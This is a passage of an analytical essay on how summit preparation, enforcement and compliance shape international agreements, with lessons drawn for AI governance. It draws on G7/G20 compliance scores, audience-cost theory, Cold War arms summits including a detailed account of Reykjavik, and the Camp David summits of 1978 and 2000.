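Their model explains why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. Either can cheat by keeping its tariff high while exporting to the other's market. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the agreement, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. With the figures they chose, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. By the same reasoning, governments could ask AI developers to publish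 their existing safety policies without worrying much about cheating, but an agreement to delay profitable models would need serious penalties.

The historical evidence mostly fits. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement. They had used sanctions only once under the old trade rules, but the World Trade Organization now authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

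The arms treaties of the late Cold War are awkward cases because they made large cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may look deeper than they were, because their depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That is a fair point about the strategic arms treaty of 1991, which the Soviet Union signed a few months before it dissolved, but it is less convincing for the missile treaty of 1987. Downs and colleagues also admit that their measure of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty.

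### What the Toronto scores measure

Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored G7 governments on their summit promises every year since 1996, and later added the G20. They choose a few pledges from each summit and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They convert the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so a summit would score 50% if every government had started work and none had finished.

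The latest G7 figures come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). Members averaged 80% compliance on 20 of the summit's 148 pledges, down from 92% and 96% for the two previous summits. This average gives credit for partial compliance. Of the 160 individual scores behind it, 106 (about two thirds) were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for none.

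G20 scores are lower. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) found average compliance of 70% on 13 of 174 pledges. The United States came last with 27%. The Biden administration had accepted the pledges in November 2024, but Donald Trump was president for most of the assessment period. Biden's pledges evidently did little to restrain a successor who disagreed with them.

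The method has serious weaknesses as a test of whether summits matter. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a promise to continue existing behaviour as a commitment, and allows credit for a government that fulfils a pledge by chance. The researchers also prefer pledges that governments can at least partly carry out within a year, which excludes some of the hardest. The G7 scored 81% on a Kananaskis pledge to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East".

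The AI figures are particularly fragile because they cover only four pledges. Kirton reports average G7 compliance of 92% on these pledges and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. One of the four, a 2019 pledge to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100%.

One Toronto finding seems to contradict Downs and his co-authors. For the 1996 G7 summit, members' compliance was 78% on the more ambitious pledges and 60% on the rest. For Kananaskis, the interim results averaged 78% on the more ambitious pledges and about 70% on the less ambitious ones. The manual gives the second figure as 35% because its author halved the scores of the less ambitious pledges. For energy pledges, Kokotsis (2026), in *G7 France*, reports 86% compliance when the wording was strong and 81% when it was weak.

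The contradiction is probably only apparent, because the researchers judge ambition mainly by the verb. They count "promote" as ambitious, even if the government had already planned to do the promoting, and "develop a roadmap" as unambitious. Yet a pledge to develop a roadmap for critical minerals had the lowest score at Kananaskis, 31%. It was unusually easy to see whether the G7 had produced one.

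Besides compliance scores, researchers can look for a summit's effect in financial markets. In *The effect of G20 summits on global financial markets*, Stracca and Lo Duca examined share prices, bond yields and measures of market risk around G20 meetings from 2007 to 2013, and found no strong, consistent and lasting effect. This is some evidence against grand claims for summits, but traders may have known what the leaders would announce and adjusted prices beforehand.

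### Do empty results do harm?

Critics of cosmetic results say that they reassure the public falsely, reduce the pressure to act, and discredit the forum that produced them.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about reassurance, though it does not come from summits. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap measure that did much less for the climate. Support recovered when the experimenters explained how little the cheap measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If people react to AI declarations in the same way, journalists and officials could limit the damage by saying plainly what a declaration leaves undone.

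It is harder to show that an empty declaration makes governments lose their sense of urgency. Attention to any danger tends to fade, and leaders often sign weak texts because they felt little urgency to begin with. The Citizen's *G20@20 report* describes a survey in which members thought the G20 was becoming less effective. Empty declarations may have discredited it in their eyes, but wars and trade disputes among the members could explain their view just as well.

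Defenders reply that governments can build on a weak text, and the ozone treaties are their best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with a partial cut in the main chemicals, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. The Protocol may have been shallow when governments signed it, as Downs and his co-authors argue, but governments later strengthened it. Still, scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and companies were developing substitutes, so the early texts were not the only reason for the stronger commitments.

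Unlike many declarations, the ozone treaties set a schedule of further meetings with the power to tighten the rules. The Toronto data also suggest that further meetings help. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* identifies ministerial meetings on the same subject and more binding language as the most plausible causes of higher compliance. The reply is therefore much stronger for a weak text that sets up further negotiations than for one that does not.

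### How a summit collapses

An outside shock can end a summit before it properly begins, as the downing of an American spy plane did in Paris in 1960. But leaders can often work around a shock if they want a result. Bitter reports that three days before the Évian summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. This gave the other G7 leaders new reason to resent their dependence on American technology, but they still agreed on AI texts. At Kananaskis the year before, tension between Iran and Israel took over the agenda, President Trump left early and the G7 issued no joint communiqué, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit*. But the leaders adopted separate statements on AI and other subjects, so that summit did not collapse either.

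A surprise demand is more dangerous when nothing is settled in advance. Suppose one leader arrives and asks for access to the other's military AI laboratories. Sherpas could have privately dismissed the idea months earlier, but a president has to refuse it in person, perhaps with reporters outside. If the demand becomes public, the leader who made it will also find it hard to withdraw it.

The effect of a walkout depends on how many leaders are attending. The other members could carry on without the United States at Johannesburg, but a summit between two leaders ends when one of them leaves.

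Some summits collapse only afterwards, when the two sides give conflicting accounts of what they agreed or why they failed to agree, as American and North Korean officials did after Hanoi in 2019. Private conversations with few note-takers and vague wording both make this more likely. Vague wording lets both leaders claim victory until they have to explain what it means. Leaders can also disown a text they have agreed, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the G7 summit at Charlevoix and then withdrew American support for the communiqué in a tweet.

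### What failure costs a leader

In a 1994 article on international crises, the political scientist James Fearon described how a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support among voters and give political rivals something to attack. He called this an *audience cost*. In his model it grows as a crisis escalates, until a leader may prefer fighting to retreating. It also makes threats more believable, because a leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to risk it. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, and so to be better at showing that they meant what they said.

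He was writing about military threats, but his reasoning also applies to a leader who vows not to come home without an inspection agreement. The vow makes the demand more credible, but it also makes a collapse more likely if the other leader has publicly ruled out inspections. A leader who promised only to open talks has much less to take back. Leaders therefore partly choose C, the cost of a failed summit in the earlier formula, by what they say beforehand.

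Michael Tomz tested the theory of audience costs in survey experiments published in 2007. Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who threatened to stop an invasion and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the beginning. Historical studies have given the theory less support. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier statements. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Other experiments suggest that a president who backs down can reduce public disapproval by citing new information.

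The disagreement is hard to settle for much the same reason that compliance figures mislead. If leaders avoid vows that would badly hurt them politically to break, historians will mostly find broken vows that did little political damage. A failed summit also differs from an empty threat, because a leader who walks out may even gain support at home by claiming to have refused a bad deal. Voters therefore probably punish some failures and reward others.

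Abroad, a collapse can discredit the officials who argued for talks and strengthen those who said the other side would never agree. How long this lasts varies widely. The failure at Reykjavik, for example, did not prevent a treaty the next year.

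## What happened at Cold War summits that opened with little agreed?

Between 1960 and 1986, American and Soviet leaders held at least five summits with little agreed in advance. The Paris summit collapsed and the Vienna summit made relations worse. Those at Glassboro, Geneva and Reykjavik had produced little by the time they closed, but important treaties followed. The Moscow summit of 1972, by contrast, concluded two and a half years of negotiation.

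### Paris 1960 and Vienna 1961

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris on 16 May 1960. They had settled nothing on Berlin, but their negotiators had come fairly close on nuclear testing. Both sides accepted the idea of banning all tests except small underground ones, which they would halt temporarily. They still disagreed about how long the halt should last and how many inspections to allow. Dwight Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan hoped to settle both questions with Nikita Khrushchev in person.

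On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured the pilot. At the Paris summit later that month, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower apologise and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise. The conference broke up before it reached its agenda, and Khrushchev withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. Preparing the text better would not have helped, because the dispute was over a flight that Eisenhower himself had approved. Negotiations on nuclear testing continued, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspections.

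John Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961 to discuss Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing, with no agreed terms on any of them. They spent much of the first day arguing about ideology. On the second day, Khrushchev announced that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which he said would end the Western powers' access rights to West Berlin. He also refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a test ban. The only substantive point in the short closing communiqué was that both countries wanted a neutral Laos.

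East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall ten weeks after the Vienna summit, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September. The summit's agreement on Laos led to a treaty in 1962, but North Vietnam kept troops there and the treaty soon broke down. Vienna is the clearest case of an unprepared meeting doing harm, especially if Holmes and Wheeler are right that it encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba.

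### Glassboro 1967 and Moscow 1972

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was in New York for a United Nations session on the Middle East war. He did not want to go to Washington, and Lyndon Johnson did not want to go to New York, so at very short notice they agreed to meet about halfway between, at a college president's house in Glassboro, New Jersey. They had agreed on little else beforehand.

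Johnson wanted to open talks on limiting missile defences. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, explained to Kosygin that if one country built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, so both would spend more and neither would be safer. Kosygin thought it perverse to restrict weapons meant to protect people. The two leaders parted on friendly terms on 25 June without an agreement or a date for talks. Three months later, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence.

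The governments announced in July 1968 that they would hold the talks after all. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted McNamara's argument in a treaty. Glassboro may have helped, because a Soviet leader heard the argument there directly. But American scientists were making the same argument to their Soviet colleagues, and the American decision to build defences gave Moscow a new reason to want limits, so the summit probably deserves only a small share of the credit.

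When Richard Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, had produced two nearly finished agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would limit each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement would freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev still had to settle some difficult points at the summit: how many missile submarines the Soviet Union could have, which older missiles it would scrap in exchange, and how much either country could enlarge its missile silos. They made little progress themselves. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled most of the points with Soviet officials in late-night sessions. Meanwhile, the official delegations waited in Helsinki with the rest of the text, then flew to Moscow for the signing on 26 May.

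The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The interim agreement did less because it limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. Long preparation had produced texts ready to sign, but the interim agreement covered only part of the problem, and the negotiators had not fully defined some terms in the ABM Treaty.

### Geneva 1985

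Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their negotiators had been holding arms talks there since March. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, the talks had stalled in October after the United States insisted that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of missile defences in space. Reagan wanted such tests for his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles.

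The leaders argued about SDI without resolving their disagreement. On the last night, US Secretary of State Shultz interrupted their coffee to report that the Soviet delegation was holding up the joint statement. By Gorbachev's account, he went out and had the problem fixed within fifteen minutes. In the statement, the leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, endorsed the principle of halving nuclear arsenals, and announced that each would visit the other's country.

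This was a typical opening summit. It gave the negotiators an aim, but they made little progress towards it over the next ten months. Gorbachev complained to Reagan in September 1986 that the two sides were not "an inch closer to an agreement on arms reduction".

### Reykjavik: a summit that only one side expected

Gorbachev made the complaint in a letter dated 15 September, in which he also suggested that he and Reagan meet soon and briefly, perhaps in Iceland or London. Reagan agreed to come if the Soviet Union released an American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, and a group of dissidents. The leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 October, 26 days after the date of the letter. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), published for the National Security Archive, includes the letter and both sides' transcripts of the meeting.

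The Americans expected to use the Reykjavik meeting to prepare for Gorbachev's later visit to the United States. Shultz advised Reagan to show progress "without permitting the impression that Reykjavik itself was a Summit". In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the best available result was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Before the Geneva summit, Reagan's staff had given him the equivalent of a graduate course on the Soviet Union, but Blanton and Savranskaya point out in *Reykjavik* that he did no real preparation this time. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he opened the first session by saying that he wanted Gorbachev's later visit to be productive.

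Gorbachev had something much larger in mind. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and two colleagues had drafted a negotiating position for him. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* describes how Gorbachev rejected it after his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev complained that it would not stun Reagan. The new version began with a 50% cut in strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers each country could use to strike the other's territory. Officials also drafted the instructions that the two leaders would give their foreign ministers if all went well. If the summit failed, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, planned for Gorbachev to list his concessions at a press conference and blame Reagan.

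### A night of bargaining over numbers

On the first morning Gorbachev proposed to halve strategic weapons and to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep work on space-based defences inside laboratories. Reagan found this "very encouraging", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but objected to the limit on testing. That afternoon he suggested that experts work on the proposals overnight.

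The two teams began at eight in the evening. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, led the Americans, and Marshal Akhromeyev led the Soviets. Rowny (1995), in *Engineer Memoirs*, remembers realising as soon as he saw Akhromeyev that the Soviets had come to make a deal. The American team had no senior military officer.

According to the Soviet minutes, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1986), Akhromeyev first wanted each country to halve every type of strategic weapon. The Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States about 1,020, so halving them would have left roughly 700 against 510. Nitze insisted on equal limits. He proposed that each country keep no more than 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, with several lower limits within those totals.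 A Soviet negotiator correctly objected that a ceiling of 1,600 was not a 50% cut for the Americans. They had about 2,200 missiles and bombers, so it would have been a cut of about 27%.

Akhromeyev then took a break to report to the Soviet leadership and came back with an offer of equal numbers. In response, Nitze dropped his lower limits from the text, though he said negotiators would have to return to them. That left the limits of 1,600 and 6,000, which both men could accept.

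The two sides agreed to count a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead toward those totals. Suppose a country had 100 such bombers with 12 weapons each. Those 1,200 weapons would count as only 100 warheads toward its limit of 6,000. A country could therefore keep well over 6,000 weapons and still comply.

The negotiators had less success with nuclear cruise missiles on ships. They argued for hours without finding a way to verify a limit. Ships fired nuclear and conventional missiles from identical launchers, so an inspector could not tell from the launcher which kind a ship carried.

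The session also stalled over Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Akhromeyev offered to remove all such missiles from Europe, but Nitze would not let the Soviet Union keep 500 or 600 warheads in Asia, partly because it could move the missiles west. Akhromeyev was unable to give way on Asia in a whole night of talks, and they referred the problem to their leaders. The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan offered to allow each country 100 warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere. Within the same session, Gorbachev gave way on Asia, proposing none in Europe, 100 in Soviet Asia and 100 on American territory, and Reagan accepted. Gorbachev also confirmed that British and French nuclear weapons would not count, although the Soviet Union had insisted for years that they should.

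### The break over laboratories

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last session reproduces the two short texts that the leaders were comparing by the second afternoon. Both provided for a 50% cut in strategic weapons within five years, and the Americans soon accepted that neither country would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The American text allowed any research, development and testing that the treaty permitted, while the Soviet text banned testing space-based defences outside laboratories.

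The treaty could not settle the dispute because the two governments read it differently. It prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences, and Akhromeyev thought that settled the question. The Americans relied on a separate statement, agreed in 1972, about defences that used new physical principles. Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, reminded the Soviet team that the Americans had spent months seeking a tighter clause on new devices and that the Soviets had refused it. The argument at Reykjavik was therefore partly about wording left unclear at the Moscow summit that concluded the treaty.

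Reagan suggested leaving the question of permitted tests to their next meeting, in Washington. Gorbachev replied that there would be no package unless they settled it now. Reagan then asked for the concession as a personal favour and said they should not fail over one word. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and conservatives were already attacking him. Gorbachev answered that people at home would call him a fool if he gave up missiles while the United States tested weapons in space. Holloway thinks the Politburo's formal approval of Gorbachev's position probably kept him from going beyond it. In Putnam's terms, each leader thought the other's wording lay outside his own win-set, the range of agreements he could get accepted at home.

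Reagan and Gorbachev broke off their talks shortly before seven in the evening, after about ten hours over two days, with no joint statement and no date for Gorbachev's visit. The two transcripts match closely, but only the Soviet one includes Reagan's parting remark that Gorbachev had not wanted an agreement anyway.

Reykjavik is famous as the summit where Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. In the last session, Gorbachev asked why the American text would eliminate only ballistic missiles in the second five years, when the Soviet text covered bombers too. Reagan said he had received a message that the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles, but that he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz agreed.

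There are good reasons to doubt that the leaders at Reykjavik could have made a deal work. In *Reykjavik Summit*, Sokov argues that the disagreement over bombers would have wrecked it even if they had compromised on SDI, because the United States was far ahead in bombers and had bases near Soviet territory. He also points out that neither country had experience destroying weapons on this scale. The later cut to 6,000 warheads took seven years instead of five, and going to zero would have taken longer.

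Reagan might not have been able to keep the promise at home either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned afterwards that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Reagan's follow-up directive, signed on 3 November, left out his talk of abolishing all nuclear weapons. An agreement signed in Iceland would probably have led to what Putnam calls involuntary defection. This supports Rusk's warning that presidents who negotiate in person may not know enough about what they are offering.

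### The allies' alarm

Western European governments relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and they learned after the summit that Reagan had offered to give up a large part of those weapons. Margaret Thatcher later wrote that it felt like an earthquake beneath her feet. In November she told the State Department that the proposals could damage European security, NATO's unity and her own position before an election, according to the department's *My Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher* (1986). But she supported halving strategic weapons and reducing intermediate-range missiles.

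General Hans-Joachim Mack, NATO's deputy supreme commander, also formally protested on behalf of senior European staff that nobody had fully consulted or briefed them about removing the missiles from Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans, Buffeted by Missile Foes and Superpower Seesaw, Wait and Worry*.

The Americans did, however, tell their allies something beforehand. A British minister told Parliament that senior American officials had briefed NATO's council shortly before the meeting (Hansard 1986), and Shultz also maintained that he had consulted carefully. The officials probably described the positions in the briefing book. They could not have consulted anyone about the bargain that included eliminating all ballistic missiles in ten years, because it took shape in Iceland.

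Afterwards it was hard to establish even what Reagan had offered. The British note of his telephone call to Thatcher records him proposing to eliminate all American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation* (2015) says this cannot be reconciled with the American record of the same call.

The damage to the alliance did not last. According to *Reykjavik and European Security*, the NATO allies concerned fully supported removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe by December. But leaders who improvise can commit countries that are not at the talks, and those countries may then try to undo the result. An AI agreement between two governments could meet the same resistance if it affected models or data centres in a third country.

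### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty and START

Gorbachev did not follow the Politburo's plan for failure. According to Chernyaev, he decided while walking to his press conference to describe the meeting as a breakthrough. Two weeks later he was now ready to allow tests of missile defences in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formulation. That seems a little overstated, since he had objected most to tests in space. The Americans declined to discuss the offer when the foreign ministers met in Vienna in November. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan.

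For some months the Soviet package blocked every agreement. The leaders had almost agreed on intermediate-range missiles, but Gorbachev would not sign a treaty on them without an agreement on missile defence. Early in 1987 he dropped that condition, and later that year he gave up the remaining 100 warheads in Asia. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed each country's inspectors to verify on site that the other had destroyed them.

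Agreement on strategic weapons took longer. Akhromeyev and Nitze negotiated again during the Washington summit, where the two governments agreed that each could have at most 4,900 of its 6,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. They did not settle how to count bombers with cruise missiles until 1990. The American military's objections to inspections at its own sites also delayed the treaty, according to Blanton and Savranskaya. Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, with the limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads from Reykjavik.

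The United States and the Soviet Union never resolved their argument over confining SDI tests to laboratories. When the Soviet Union signed START, it stated that it might withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty. SDI was already shrinking by then, and when the United States did leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START. The disagreement that ended the 1986 summit did not prevent the INF Treaty or START, although Gorbachev could not have known this at the time.

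### Was it the meeting or the years before it?

Historians agree that Reykjavik helped produce the two treaties but disagree on how much the meeting itself contributed. Garthoff, in *Reykjavik Summit*, considers the meeting a breakthrough in retrospect, although it ended in disarray. Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, a State Department history, credits the leaders with having "propelled" both negotiations.

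Several Americans who took part gave more weight to the work of earlier years. Shultz wrote that officials had raised every issue long before the announcement and had debated some for decades. He went to Iceland with a thick book of positions that the whole American government had approved. Officials and experts had also spent most of that August reviewing the issues in detail, as the notetaker Thomas Simons described in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986).

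The details support them, as very little in the final numbers was new. When Nitze proposed his limits during the night, the Soviet side complained that he was repeating an offer the Americans had made in Geneva on 18 September. Rowny had discussed ways of counting bombers and cruise missiles with two Soviet experts at a conference shortly before the summit, and recognised the ideas when Akhromeyev proposed them. The United States had first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles worldwide in 1981.

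But the Soviet Union first accepted these numbers at Reykjavik, and it did so because Gorbachev overruled his own officials. He rejected their draft before he left Moscow. Akhromeyev accepted equal limits only after consulting the leadership in the middle of the night, and Gorbachev personally gave up most of the missiles in Asia. This is good evidence that a summit date makes a leader settle disputes inside the government. However, it had this effect only on the Soviet side. The Americans had not expected to decide anything, and Reagan arrived with no new position on testing.

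Gorbachev could in principle have made the same concessions by letter, and he had strong reasons to make them eventually. He told his aides that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race, so he might have given way in 1987 or 1988 without a summit in Iceland. But he could hardly have formed the same impression of Reagan by letter. Chernyaev noticed that Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan to his inner circle as he had before, and believed that a certain trust began at the summit. Two days afterward, however, Gorbachev was still telling the Politburo that Reagan had a caveman outlook, though he may have said so to suit his audience.

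The experts deserve credit for almost all the terms, and the meeting for making Gorbachev choose among them sooner than he otherwise would have. Little had been agreed before Reykjavik, but both delegations had prepared thoroughly and knew the other's weapons, proposals and objections well enough to turn a leader's general offer into figures overnight. Officials in the next American administration still thought the risk too great to repeat, and Sokov reports that "no more Reykjaviks" was a slogan among them.

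## What happened at Camp David, Copenhagen, Singapore and Hanoi?

Three later pairs of summits allow a closer comparison, because the two meetings in each pair dealt with much the same dispute after different preparation. Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton each took Middle Eastern leaders to Camp David, the American president's country retreat. The UN climate conferences in Copenhagen and Paris both sought a global agreement. Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, and again in Hanoi eight months later.

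### Camp David, 1978: one text and about twenty drafts

Carter invited President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David in September 1978. Sadat had gone to Jerusalem the previous November to show that he wanted peace, but by summer the peace process was languishing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's records. The three countries had met at Leeds Castle in England that July but settled nothing, and Egypt and Israel had no agreed text.

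The Camp David talks followed a lot of preparation. Israeli and Egyptian diplomats had met directly dozens of times, the Center for Israel Education notes, and an American diplomat, Roy Atherton, had spent eight months on an outline of general principles. In August, Carter's advisers worked out a strategy at a country house in Virginia. Carter thought they were aiming too low. In his diary for 31 August, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, he wrote that he wanted to resolve as many problems as possible instead of issuing a declaration of principles.

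The next day his officials discussed the consequences of failure, in a meeting minuted by the National Security Council (1978). The director of the CIA thought these need not be dramatic if the United States kept working for peace. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, feared that Arab governments would stop believing in American leadership and that Sadat might gamble on another war. They did not settle how much harm a failed summit would do, which is C in the earlier formula. The officials also discussed ways to protect Israel if it withdrew from occupied land, including demilitarised zones and early-warning sites.

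The summit began badly. Sadat presented a harsh opening proposal, although he had privately given Carter three pages of concessions he was willing to make. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings* lists three sessions between Carter, Begin and Sadat on the second and third days, and none after that. Carter negotiated with each side separately for the rest of the summit.

Aharon Barak, a lawyer in the Israeli delegation, suggested that the Americans write a draft themselves, according to The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*. Negotiators call this method a *single negotiating text*. The mediator writes a complete agreement and asks each side what is wrong with it, then rewrites it and asks again. Neither side has to make the other an offer, so neither risks conceding something and getting nothing in return, and everyone can see how much is still in dispute.

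*A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, the first full American draft, was far from complete. The 9 September version, by the American official Harold Saunders, had a blank for the closing date and an empty half-page in the part on the West Bank and Gaza. The Israelis saw a draft on 10 September and argued over it until three in the morning. Later that morning Carter took Sadat through a revised version. On 13 September Carter spent almost eleven hours drafting with only Aharon Barak and Sadat's aide Osama el-Baz. Two days later the Egyptians were ready to leave, but Carter persuaded Sadat to wait until Sunday, 17 September, when the leaders signed two framework agreements.

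One framework set the terms of a peace treaty under which Israel would leave the Sinai peninsula. The other promised self-government to the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza, followed by talks on their final status. William Quandt, who worked on this second text for Carter, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* that it went through about twenty versions and that its language was designed to hide how far apart the two delegations were. Egypt wanted the text to mention Israel's obligation to withdraw from occupied territory, but Begin would accept only a vaguer reference to the UN resolution that contained it.

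The final day also produced a serious misunderstanding. Saunders's draft had said that Israel would build no new settlements "during these negotiations", and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had put brackets around those words in his copy. Nobody settled which negotiations the phrase meant. Carter believed that Begin had promised a freeze of about a year, but Begin's letter offered a freeze only for the three months set aside for negotiating the treaty with Egypt. Carter sent the letter back, but a quarrel about Jerusalem then diverted the leaders' attention. They signed before a new letter came, and the next day Begin sent the same letter again.

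Turning the first framework into the Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty of March 1979 took six more months and a trip by Carter to the Middle East. Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai in 1982. The plan for Palestinian self-government became "a dead letter", in the words of Quandt (2016). Yet on 12 September, during the summit, Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, had thought Sinai so intractable that he suggested an agreement on the West Bank and Gaza alone.

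### Camp David, 2000: no text and three accounts of the failure

Clinton's summit with Ehud Barak, Israel's prime minister, and Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, opened on 11 July 2000. It was meant to settle the whole conflict, including the disputes over borders, refugees and Jerusalem that negotiators had put off since the Oslo agreement of 1993.

Arafat had asked for more time for preparatory talks, and for an Israeli withdrawal that earlier agreements had promised. Malley, a member of Clinton's team, and Agha, an adviser to the Palestinians, write that he warned the Americans in June that a summit would explode in the president's face. American officials largely agreed that the risk of failure was too great without more preparation. But Barak said that his negotiators had no more concessions to make before a summit, and that his government would fall within weeks without one. The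 Palestinians were also threatening to declare a state on 13 September. Clinton went ahead, and promised Arafat that there would be "no finger-pointing" if the talks failed.

The two sides had held months of preliminary talks before the summit, but they had no negotiating text. According to Malley and Agha, the Americans presented the main proposals orally, and these would have filled no more than a few pages. Barak would not discuss substance with Arafat in person because he feared Arafat would put Israel's concessions on record. He meant to keep his final position secret until Arafat moved, but Arafat would not move until he saw it. A single text drafted by the mediator might have eased this problem, because it would not have committed either side.

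In *Lost in the Woods*, Miller (2020), one of the American negotiators, contrasts Carter's control of the drafts with his own team's habit of changing direction whenever it met an obstacle. The Americans had promised to show Israel every idea first. On the fourth day Barak made them change a paper, and Miller thinks the summit was effectively over from then on. Carter had also shown his draft to the Israelis before the Egyptians, but Vance went back to the Israelis and told them which of their changes he had rejected.

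The two summits also handled the hardest subjects differently. In 1978 the leaders made a firm deal on Sinai and covered their disagreement about the Palestinians with vague language. In 2000 the rule was that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Clinton said afterwards that the parties had explored leaving Jerusalem for later and rejected the idea. By then the Palestinians distrusted ambiguous wording because they believed Israel had used earlier ambiguities to its advantage. Vague language of the kind Carter had used was probably no longer an option, partly because of how it had turned out.

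The summit closed on 25 July with a joint statement setting out principles for further talks (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Trilateral Statement*, 2000). The same day, Clinton praised Barak's courage and said that Barak had moved further than Arafat from his starting position, "maybe because they had been preparing for it longer" (Clinton, *Remarks on the Middle East Peace Summit and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2000). He insisted that he was not condemning Arafat, but most listeners concluded that he was. A Palestinian uprising began at the end of September. Clinton proposed more detailed terms in December, and the two sides made further progress at Taba in Egypt in January 2001, but Clinton left office that month and Barak lost an election soon afterwards.

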